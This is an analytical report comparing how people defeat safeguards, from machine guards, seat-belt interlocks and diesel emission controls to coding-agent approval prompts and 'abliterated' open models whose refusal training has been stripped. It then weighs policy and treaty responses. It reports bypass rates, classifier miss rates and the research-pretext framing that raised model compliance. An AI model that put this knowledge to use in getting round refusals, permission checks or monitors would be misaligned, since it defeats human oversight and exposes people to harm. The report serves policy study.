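DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports a lower figure from a later survey, to which 839 people, most of them safety specialists, responded between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated guards on 27.2 per cent of machines, 10 per cent permanently and 17.2 per cent only for certain tasks. In wood and metalworking the total was 29.6 per cent. More than half of the respondents believed that tampering had become less common over the previous ten years. The decline is probably real, but its size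 is uncertain because the first survey covered protective devices and the second covered machines.

In the later survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents said that workers often or constantly defeated movable guards, such as doors with a switch. Only 14.9 per cent said so of devices that don't enclose the danger, such as light barriers, which usually disturb the work less. Respondents named fault-finding (63.3 per cent), setting up (52.1 per cent) and repairs (51.1 per cent) as the tasks for which workers most often defeat guards. All three require a worker to watch moving parts closely. If the machine provides no safe way to do that, the worker must either defeat the guard or leave the job undone.

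About half of the respondents (50.8 per cent) knew of a case in which a supervisor had been aware of the tampering, and only 17 per cent could rule it out. In a factory where supervisors know about tampering, the expected penalty for it is close to zero, regardless of the law.

KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article by Apfeld, recommends that designers first give workers as little reason as possible to defeat a guard. After that, they should make the guard harder to defeat, for instance with coded switches, and have the machine's controls detect any defeat. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, also calls for designers to reduce the motive. In the inequality for removal, the advice is to lower B before raising C. For example, a slow-running mode that lets a fitter safely watch the tool with the door open would lower B.

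### The seat-belt interlock

In August 1973 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began requiring an interlock in all new cars. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), a car would start only if the driver was seated and had fastened the front belts or pulled them out by more than four inches. Drivers had found ways to silence earlier belt reminders, and the agency hoped an interlock would be harder to get around.

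The seat-belt interlock got more people to wear belts. The Truth About Cars' *1974* (2011) quotes an academic study in which 7 per cent of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts in 1973 cars with a warning buzzer, against 48 per cent in 1974 cars with the interlock.

There seems to be no reliable figure for how many owners disabled the interlock. The 52 per cent who were not fully belted include people who had disabled it and people who had buckled up to start the car and then unbuckled. Some owners may also have disconnected a faulty interlock and kept wearing their belts, so the share who disabled it could be higher than 52 per cent.

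Faults in the seat belt interlock gave careful drivers a reason to remove it too. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting because the sensor mistook it for a person. The override button for such cases sometimes failed as well. Carmakers had only about six months to prepare. In some models, owners could disable the system in moments, and many did.

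Drivers also complained to Congress, which in 1974 barred NHTSA from requiring the interlock and allowed owners and dealers to remove existing ones. A few years later the agency surveyed belt use again. Automotive Fleet reported that many interlocks had been disconnected and that, across cars of all ages, only about 20 per cent of occupants wore belts. The agency still found unusually high belt use in 1974 and 1975 models and attributed it to the interlocks, so some owners had evidently left them connected even after removal became legal.

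### Emission controls on diesel trucks

Diesel pickups leave the factory with equipment and software that reduce exhaust pollution, but owners can buy kits to remove these controls. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that people removed the controls from more than 550,000 trucks between 2009 and 2020. The estimate is based on evidence from about five years of the agency's investigations into the trade in these kits.

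The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions* puts the tampered trucks at around 15 per cent of the diesel trucks sold with emissions controls in that period. The EPA's investigators used sales records, inspections and interviews, so the figure is firmer than the German guesses. But the EPA stressed that it counted only the tampering its investigations had uncovered and was not estimating the overall rate, so the true share is probably higher.

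Owners mostly want better mileage, more power or a different look. Sellers encourage the belief that the controls damage the truck. The reporters Wolfe and Tempus quote a Florida parts dealer who advertised that one emission system was "putting your engine through hell" and recommended deleting it. An owner who believes this expects to gain function by removing the safeguard, so L is negative.

The owner bears almost none of the harm, since everybody nearby breathes the extra pollution. The EPA expects the altered trucks to emit more than 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes, or about one ton each. Tampering is illegal under federal law, but The Day reports that many retailers advertised the devices openly and often escaped penalties, partly because the EPA lacked the staff and money to pursue them.

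### Automatic approval in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. A command can delete files or leak passwords, so many agents ask the user before running one. Millions of people can switch off this human-approval interlock in the settings, and the agents' makers can record how many do.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People who had used it in fewer than 50 sessions let it run with fully automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40 per cent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent among newer users. Some of them had apparently stopped approving each action and started supervising the agent instead. With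 a weapon, this would be a change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62 per cent of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about system commands. Where the agent still asked, users approved 97 per cent of requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93 per cent.

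Most commands are harmless and even a careful user would approve them, so a 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that approval has become a formality. To test whether it had, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

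The testers may have been less careful than real users, because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also stood to benefit from a poor result, since it was about to replace the requests with *auto mode*, in which a classifier checks each action. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. In an earlier and harder test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, it missed 17 per cent. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who does review every action.

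Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans from 14 August 2026. For those users, Anthropic itself has removed the human approval step from normal operation, much as if DODAAM had started shipping its turret in automatic mode with a better target filter.

Independent evidence supports this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. By type of action, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools. The sample was not representative, and people may understate their own carelessness.

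Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as others to often approve its actions without close review (61 against 67 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance). Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70 against 43 per cent). Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions this way, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also approved most types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

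People seem to turn off approval mainly because they get so many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of requests per session. At five seconds each, 200 requests would take almost 17 minutes. In another 31, the user had approved a request that showed the command but not what it would do to the files. The reports help explain why users turn approval off, but they can't be used to estimate how many do, because they only cover cases where something went wrong.

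For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. An agent that learned to stop asking about whatever its user always approves could permanently remove a safeguard because the user was tired.

Claude Code users still reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to run a single action. Plans come up less often and are easier to check against what the user wanted.

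### Stripped models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main website where people share open models. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models, ten times as many as in 2024. Other counts range from about 8,600 to more than 15,000, depending on which labels are included and whether repackaged copies are too.

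The number of entries has grown partly because abliteration has become easier. NPR describes software that automates it and can finish in a few minutes on some models, so publishers no longer need specialist skill. Many of the thousands of entries are versions of the same few originals in different sizes and file formats.

Download figures show how many people use stripped models a little better than a count of the models does, since one model could have a million users and a thousand others none. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, puts total downloads of abliterated models in the millions. Orr's company, Alice, sells AI security, but Hugging Face's own download counts make the claim believable. On one page of the site, they range from about 5,000 for some stripped models to 2.77 million for another.

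These download counts don't show how many people use the stripped models, because a company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times, while one person may download it once and share it with a whole forum. Estimating what share of open-model users prefer a stripped copy would also require comparable figures for the originals, and there seems to be no published estimate. The counts also don't show what people asked the models after downloading them.

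People's known motives for removing refusals vary. NPR found accounts that used abliterated models to make pornography, a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a forum member who wanted help with scam calls. Security researchers and police also have uses for a model that doesn't refuse. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the abliteration tools, objects on principle to a few companies deciding what a model may answer. Others are annoyed when a model refuses harmless requests. Nobody has measured how large each group is.

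### Annoyance, lost function and penalties

The table sets the cases side by side. The percentages measure different things, so their order means little.

| Safeguard | Basis of the figure | Result | Main reasons for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guards, Germany, 2003–2005 | Estimates by about 1,000 experts | 37% of devices defeated, 14% permanently | Speed, visibility, fault clearing |
| Machine guards, Germany, 2020–2022 | Estimates by 839 respondents | 27.2% of machines affected, 10% permanently | Fault-finding, setting up, repairs |
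| Seat-belt interlock, US, 1974 | Belt use in a study | 48% belted; share of interlocks disabled unknown | Nuisance, faults |
| Diesel emission controls, US, 2009–2020 | Cases that the EPA investigated | At least 550,000 trucks, about 15% | Power, mileage, look |
| Approval in Claude Code, 2026 | Maker's usage records | 25% of sessions start with checks bypassed | Number of requests |
| Refusals in open models, 2026 | Models listed on one website | Over 6,000 stripped models; share of users unknown | Mixed, unmeasured |

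Annoyance is the best-supported explanation, because two of the sources compare different safeguards used by the same kind of person. German workers defeat doors far more often than light barriers, and Claude Code users scrutinise plans but approve single commands with little checking. In both cases people tolerate the less disruptive control. Ease of removal explains less. Almost any factory could spare the twelve minutes it takes to defeat a guard, and the job needs no materials, yet the experts estimate that workers leave most guards in place.

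Losing a safeguard's function deters people less than one might expect. A machine guard protects the worker who defeats it, and without it that worker could lose a hand. But an accident on any given day is unlikely, and KANBrief reports that workers often considerably underestimate the danger. They therefore put too low a value on L. Truck owners have even less reason to hesitate, since emission controls protect other people and removing them may improve the truck. Refusals resemble emission controls in this respect.

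The evidence on penalties is the weakest. Tampering was illegal but common in both Germany and the United States, as the term pF would predict where supervisors ignore it and sellers advertise in public. But none of these studies compares similar places with strict and lax enforcement, so they don't show how much strict enforcement would achieve. DGUV finds that management's attitude to tampering is correlated with how much of it happens, and 66.9 per cent of its respondents named a clear commitment from top management as an especially effective remedy.

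If annoyance matters this much, a developer can keep more people on the original model by making it refuse fewer harmless requests. A novelist who wants to write crime scenes would then have no reason to look for a copy with the refusal training removed, though someone who wants to build a weapon still would.

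## Can law and inspection make up for a control that comes off?

A rule against removing a safeguard works mainly through the expected penalty, pF, so it needs both a real chance of detection (p) and a loss that matters to the holder (F). If the authorities traced one in every 100,000 models whose refusals were privately removed, a $1 million fine would add an average of only $10 to the cost of removal. Most existing rules raise F more than p, and several apply to someone other than the person who removes the control.

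### The Pentagon's directive

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, annotated the revised text in *NOTEWORTHY*. Under the directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Horowitz's view of the Phalanx implies, this does not require a person to approve each shot.

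Designers must also include anti-tamper mechanisms suited to the harm that could follow from an unintended attack or from interference by "unauthorized parties". That term covers an enemy hacker but not a commander who orders the automatic mode. The directive also calls for clear procedures that let trained operators turn a system's functions on and off. This makes sense for a gun that may malfunction, but it means official policy favours easy-to-use switches.

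The strongest part of the directive is a review by three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. It covers any weapon with an autonomous mode, even one that also has a mode that requires approval. The 2023 version added a requirement for a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. Acquisition officials must also record why a weapon doesn't need one. Senior officials are therefore fairly likely to learn of an engineer adding an automatic mode to a remotely controlled gun, but not of a crew switching to a mode the officials have already approved.

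Many of the weapons that most need to act fast are exempt from the review. It does not apply to supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against urgent or massed attacks, if they target equipment, not people. Scharre points out that the old version required people to be near such a weapon, where they could shut it down by hand, and that the new one does not. The deputy defense secretary can also waive most of the review when there is an urgent military need.

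An officer who ignores the directive risks their career, which gives F some weight. But the directive is department policy, and the department can change it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026, which aims to speed up AI adoption, "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. The group doesn't quote the passage and campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, so its reading needs some caution. If it is right, the department dropped the rule by an order from the top, much as an army drops an approval step.

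### A limit in a contract

A supplier can try to keep a control in place by writing it into the terms of sale. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected those limits, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that Anthropic be designated a "supply chain risk". According to Human Rights Watch, Hegseth quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted the government's new condition allowing "any lawful use" of the products.

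A contract of this kind resembles a code kept by someone outside the gun crew, because the customer needs the supplier's continued cooperation. It is weaker than a permissive action link because the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. The function it lost by rejecting Anthropic's terms, L, was therefore only the difference between Anthropic's models and the next best. The penalty in this case also fell on Anthropic, which wanted the control, and the Pentagon lost little by rejecting it.

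The contract would have had a narrow reach even if the Pentagon had accepted it. Phalanx and Patriot have had automatic modes for decades, and those modes work without a language model.

### The UN talks

On 21 November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to start developing rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will write the text in 2027 and 2028. The states have yet to decide whether it will be binding.

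The convention's 128 states decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover the technology. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

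The experts already have a draft, which the Netherlands, as the group's chair, revised at successive sessions from 2024 onward, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would bar states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used within the laws of war, apart from a few for training and for developing countermeasures. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels". Turkey used that ambiguity to argue that the wording should not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a UN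 transcript.

Legal review of substantially modified weapons, one of the less prominent provisions, may matter more for removable controls. In a separate UN transcript, another delegation gave particular importance to these reviews and to requirements that make a weapon's actions traceable. Under such a review, a state would treat a new automatic mode as a new weapon. As with the Pentagon's version, the review would not cover a crew that uses a mode the weapon already has, and the state would presumably review itself.

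A treaty can work without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, though neither has compliance measures. But armies lose little by giving up those weapons. In the earlier drone swarm example, one gun stopped eight drones in automatic mode and three with careful approval. A state that expects such attacks has a much larger B and will want evidence that its rivals are following the rule too.

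### Proving that a person fired

Inspectors could easily check a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles, because such vehicles usually have no room for a driver or pilot. A rule that allows remote control but forbids automatic firing is far harder to check. Gubrud and Altmann observe that converting a remotely controlled weapon to fire automatically might take only a software switch. An army could show an inspector a turret in approval mode and change the setting the next day. Gubrud and Altmann also consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that the software has no automatic option at all, and think such checks would be too intrusive for states to accept.

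The proposed solution is to verify each use of the weapon afterward. The operator's console would record what the operator saw, their hands on the controls, the commands, and identity codes for the operator and the responsible commander. The codes could be stored in physical keys required to operate the weapon. The state would keep this record, so no foreign inspector would learn its tactics.

To stop the state from altering the record later, a device on the console would calculate a *hash* of it, a short code that a standard formula derives from the whole file. Changing even one digit of the file produces a different hash. A typical hash has 256 binary digits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ values, so a forger has practically no chance of finding an altered file that matches the old hash. The device would store the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box"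 because anyone could examine its hardware and software.

A second glass box on the weapon would detect each shot and record its time. The console would also send the hash over the communications link to this box, which would store it. Suppose the console logs a command at 14:03:10, and the weapon logs the matching hash and a shot at 14:03:11. This sequence fits a human command. If the weapon logs another shot at 14:03:14 with no matching hash, nobody at that console ordered it.

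Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit periodically to collect the hashes and examine the boxes. If they suspected an illegal attack, they could ask the state for the full record and compare it with the stored hash. The hash alone would reveal nothing useful to a spy. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that a quota of random checks could supplement investigations of suspicious events.

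This answers the most common objection to verification, that states will never open their software to foreigners, who might not understand it anyway. But a hash shows only that nobody changed a record after the box sealed it, not that the record was true. A state could let software give the commands and feed the camera a fake video of an operator's hands. Such a video was hard to make in 2013, but AI now makes it easy, so inspectors would have to secure the cameras and controls as well as the boxes.

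The scheme also covers only weapons that the state has registered. An army could keep some of its turrets without glass boxes, and a machine gun on a robotic mount is much easier to hide than a nuclear missile. Gubrud and Altmann reply that a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing in autonomous mode, which would be hard to hide. That argument is weaker for defensive guns, because their proposal would let some of these fire automatically at incoming missiles and shells under human supervision. An army would therefore have a lawful reason to develop and test much of the technology.

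Jamming would also cause trouble, because the hash travels over the same sort of link as the operator's approval. A weapon that loses its link must either hold fire or create a record that looks like a violation. And a state at war is unlikely to let inspectors near the front, and may claim that the enemy destroyed the records.

The records could at least help expose nominal approval, which an interlock cannot do. They would show when each target appeared on the screen and when the operator approved it, so an investigator could see if someone had approved 40 targets after half a second each. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to hold fire unless they have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado would not have met this standard.

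They also want national laws that punish violations and require soldiers and citizens to report them. A duty to report might raise p more cheaply than any device, since a gun crew knows which mode it used.

### When a maker answers for a missing guard

Factory law has dealt with removed safeguards for much longer. In the United States, workers' compensation laws usually prevent injured employees from suing their employer, so they often sue the machine's maker instead. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided three important cases about guards that were altered or removed after the machine was sold.

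In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had bought a moulding machine with a safety gate and interlocks that stopped it from running while the gate was open. The company wanted to mould beads directly onto a nylon cord, but the gate was in the way, so it cut a hole in it. A 17-year-old operator's hand went through the hole and was badly injured between the moulds. The interlocks still worked, but they didn't stop the machine because the gate was closed.

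The court ruled that the maker was not liable because the buyer had destroyed a key safety feature after the sale, no matter how foreseeable that was. A maker does not have to design safety features that nobody can get round, or track its machines from owner to owner to see how people use them. This leaves the maker with little legal reason to raise C, the cost of removal, once the guard is good enough to sell.

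The protection does not cover a maker that intended its machine to be used without the guard. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a case against a forklift's maker go forward because there was evidence that the overhead guard was meant to be removable. The Super aEgis II, which has an unsupervised mode as a standard feature, is closer to that forklift than to the moulding machine. The comparison would rarely help the gun's victims, because American law largely protects companies that build weapons to the government's specifications.

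*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) concerned a meat grinder that Hobart made in 1961. A grocery store had removed the guard, and the grinder injured the hand of Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old employee. The machine had no warning against using it without a guard. Hobart knew that many buyers took the guards off, and it started putting warnings on its grinders in 1962.

The court held that a maker who is not liable for a machine's design can still be liable for failing to warn. A warning costs far less than a machine that resists every alteration, and the maker is often in the best position to learn how customers misuse its products. The jury in the federal trial assigned 5 per cent of the responsibility to Hobart and 95 per cent to the store. After a partial retrial, Liriano bore a third of the responsibility.

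No court seems to have applied these cases to an open AI model. By analogy with *Robinson*, a developer whose model refuses harmful requests would not be liable for harm caused after a stranger fine-tunes the refusals away. *Lopez* suggests a counterargument against developers who design a model for others to modify, as Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 expressly allows. But a developer who lets people modify a model for any purpose does not necessarily intend them to use it without its safeguards.

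The duty to warn fits models poorly. Liriano needed the warning and was himself in danger, so a label might have saved his hand. A warning on a model's download page reaches the holder, who may want the refusals gone, but not the victim of a scam or a cyberattack. It could still help a company that weakens a model's refusals by accident.

### The EU's threshold for modifiers

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, treats a person who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer, with a manufacturer's duties. Whether a modification is substantial depends largely on whether it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.

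The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose AI models, but it depends on the amount of computing used. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others.

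GPU hours convert to operations as follows:

**operations = GPU hours × 3,600 × operations per second**

A modern data-centre GPU can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format developers commonly use for training. At that speed, the roughly 2,200 GPU hours that Anthropic's first abliteration of GLM-5.3 took would amount to 7.9 × 10²¹ operations (2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵). Real jobs run well below full speed, so the true figure was probably lower. The table applies the same speed, and a price of $2 per GPU hour, to the other cases.

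| Job or threshold | GPU hours | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping Kimi K2.5 | Under 250 | Under 9 × 10²⁰ | Under $500 |
| Stripping GLM-5.3, practised team | 600 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | $1,200 |
| Stripping GLM-5.3, first attempt | 2,200 | 7.9 × 10²¹ | $4,400 |
| A third of 10²³ operations | About 9,300 | 3.3 × 10²² | About $18,500 |
| A third of 10²⁵ operations | About 926,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About $1.85 million |

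Even the largest of the three jobs used less than a quarter of the computing needed to reach the lower threshold, and it would have to be about 420 times larger to reach the higher one. Abliteration also edits the weights without further training, so it is unclear whether all of its computing would count. The Commission designed the threshold to identify people who have in effect built a new model, not people who remove refusals, so someone can remove nearly all of a model's refusals and still legally be an ordinary user.

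Lowering the threshold would also make providers out of thousands of small firms that fine-tune open models for harmless purposes with similar amounts of computing. A test like the one for machinery, based on whether the change made the product more dangerous, would better separate these firms from those that remove refusals. A firm would then have to measure its model's refusals before and after fine-tuning, which would also help it notice if some were lost by accident.

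The Act puts more responsibility on the original developer. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, even if they publish the weights. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for safeguards that withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer releases the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer is also much easier to find than an anonymous modifier, so both p and F are substantial. But no one yet knows how to train refusals that withstand a determined holder. If a regulator applied the requirement literally, developers of the most capable models might have no lawful way to publish their weights.

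The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that are used exclusively for military purposes, so an army's turret falls outside it.

### The site that hosts the copies

Websites that distribute models can find stripped copies more easily than regulators can, because the people who publish these copies usually label them with words such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy does not ban removing refusals as such, and a stripped model has many possible uses.

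In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as abliterated for offensive hacking. The same publisher still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site in November, available to users who accepted certain conditions. Models that other publishers marketed for attacks also stayed up. When Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only the first one, Hugging Face did not answer.

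The case suggests that the name mattered at least as much as the model's abilities. If so, a publisher can keep a model from being taken down by giving it a duller name. A host could instead test popular uploads with a standard set of harmful requests, but the results would not show what a model was designed for, since a security team and a criminal may want the same file.

A host can also act against a model without removing it. Hugging Face describes making a flagged model less visible, asking its owner to make it private, and restricting who may download it. The process depends heavily on users, but under Hugging Face's *Moderation* instructions, a person who reports a model also opens a public discussion about it, which might put some people off reporting. GitHub, the largest host of software code, is cautious for similar reasons. Under its *Active malware or exploits* policy, GitHub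 makes restrictions on security research temporary where feasible and does not aim to purge every copy.

Takedowns raise C for people who would rather download a stripped model than make one. In the earlier example, a small competitor that would gain $1,800 switched to a stripped model because a free copy cut its total cost from $2,000 to $1,600. If the host deletes the only copy, the competitor's cost returns to $2,000 and it keeps the refusals. But if the competitor can find another copy in an hour, valued at $50, its total cost is $1,650 and it still switches.

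Experience with image models suggests that a model banned from one site often reappears on another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai, a model-sharing site, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where the processors had no similar effect on policy. A legal duty on all large hosts would close that gap, at least among companies that authorities can find and penalize.

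Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves but says mass distribution is different. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, replies that abliteration merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Even Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the foundation for the method, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn".

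Taking down the stripped copy of GLM-5.3 has limited benefit because the original model remains available, and Fasano and colleagues got past its refusals in most attempts without changing the weights. The takedown mainly hinders people who want a model to work for hours without supervision.

Several proposals would require hosts to do more. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host must already provide a way to report illegal content and can become liable if it leaves such content up after learning of it. A stripped model is not illegal in itself, so these rules would apply only if lawmakers banned a particular kind. Britain has moved toward such a ban with a 2025 government bill that makes it an offence to possess or supply a model designed to produce images of child sexual abuse.

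Regulators have also started to look at tools that create fake nude images. AI Forensics (2026), a European research group, audited nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face in July. Seven made such images without a bypass, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), and the finding brought scrutiny in the EU and Britain. The audit left out private and restricted tools. A host can inspect those too, which is a good reason to place a duty on the host rather than rely on outsiders.

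### Copies that nobody can inspect

Detection is easiest when the supplier runs the model, because every request passes through an interface that the company controls, as The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* points out. If a law required suppliers to test the models their customers fine-tune, an inspector would have a good chance of catching violations by asking the company for its records.

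A state can count its own turrets, and a treaty organisation could inspect the registered ones if the state let it in. But inspectors cannot learn from a visit how the army will set the turrets in an emergency, which is why Gubrud and Altmann would rely on records of each shot.

A company that rents out GPUs knows who is paying but usually not what the customer is computing. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Removing GLM-5.3's refusal training would hardly stand out, because many ordinary customers rent an eight-GPU server for longer than the eleven and a half days the job would take.

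Once the stripped copy is on a private computer, neither the developer nor the host has a routine way to see it. Police may find it if they seize the computer for another reason. A law against possession can then add to the owner's sentence, but it doesn't help police decide whose computer to search.

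## Do removable safeguards prevent harm or only reassure?

A removable safeguard probably stops some people who act on impulse or give up easily, but nobody has measured how much harm this prevents. Removing a firing interlock affects only one gun, while the protection on an open model can disappear for everyone once somebody publishes a copy with the refusal training removed. A safeguard can even add to the harm if a developer publishes a model because it tested well and would otherwise have kept it private.

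### People who keep the default or give up

The available counts and estimates, which cover cases from factory guards to coding agents, suggest that most holders leave a safeguard in place at any given time. Even a control that many people disconnect can change behaviour, as the seat-belt interlock did. Open models differ in one respect, because someone who wants a model without the safeguard can download a version that already has it removed.

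The best evidence on whether refusals stop casual misuse comes from a pilot test that the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism published in July 2026. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open, to requests for help with terrorism. The testers asked each question once and did not argue with a refusal or try a jailbreak. Their requests stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be for research.

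The models complied with 17 per cent of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42 per cent of those that claimed to be research, although the technical content was the same. Suppose 100 people state a harmful purpose. At these rates, 17 get an answer. If 60 per cent of the others give up and the rest try once more with a research pretext, about 14 more get an answer, so the refusals stop 69 people. If only 20 per cent give up, the refusals stop 55. The benefit depends heavily on how persistent people are, which the pilot did not measure.

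Protection also varied by subject. Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about subjects such as avoiding detection. In 15 per cent of all answers, the model warned that the request was dangerous but gave the information anyway. A test that counts refusals by searching for typical phrases could easily mark such an answer as safe.

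Two of the 27 models were copies with their refusals removed, which anyone could download, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Overall, the 27 models fully refused 57 per cent of requests. Leaving out the two stripped copies raises that to about 61 per cent, if each model received the same number of requests. Stripping therefore removed a safeguard that had stopped about six requests in ten, far fewer than the 95 per cent that Llama 2 refused in Lermen and colleagues' test. A holder gains less by removing refusals from a model whose refusals were already weak.

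The testers judged that about a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. They graded only what the models wrote, so the result does not measure what a would-be attacker could do with it. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and two stripped models are too few to represent the thousands in circulation.

### Time for defenders

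Delay is another possible benefit, because defenders can use the time to repair software before attackers get a capable model. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the closed model Opus 4.6, from February. CAISI also found the two about equal in its own tests. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers its result on longer attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

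AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would soon match the sharp improvement that came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it in August.

Refusal training contributes very little to this delay. The delay exists because open models are less capable when they are released, and it would exist even if their developers had never trained them to refuse. Refusal training adds only the time between a model's release and the first copy with the refusals removed, which was days for GLM-5.3.

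Suppose a software company publishes a repair for a serious flaw, and every month half of the computers that still have the flaw install it. A five-month gap in ability would protect the roughly 97 per cent of computers repaired in that time, while a week's delay from refusals would protect about 15 per cent.

An extra week still helps defenders who are already racing to repair a flaw and planning in hours. In October 2026, several teams found a critical flaw in PHP, the software behind many websites. The plan was to distribute the repair before announcing the flaw, but the secrecy broke down more than six hours early, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

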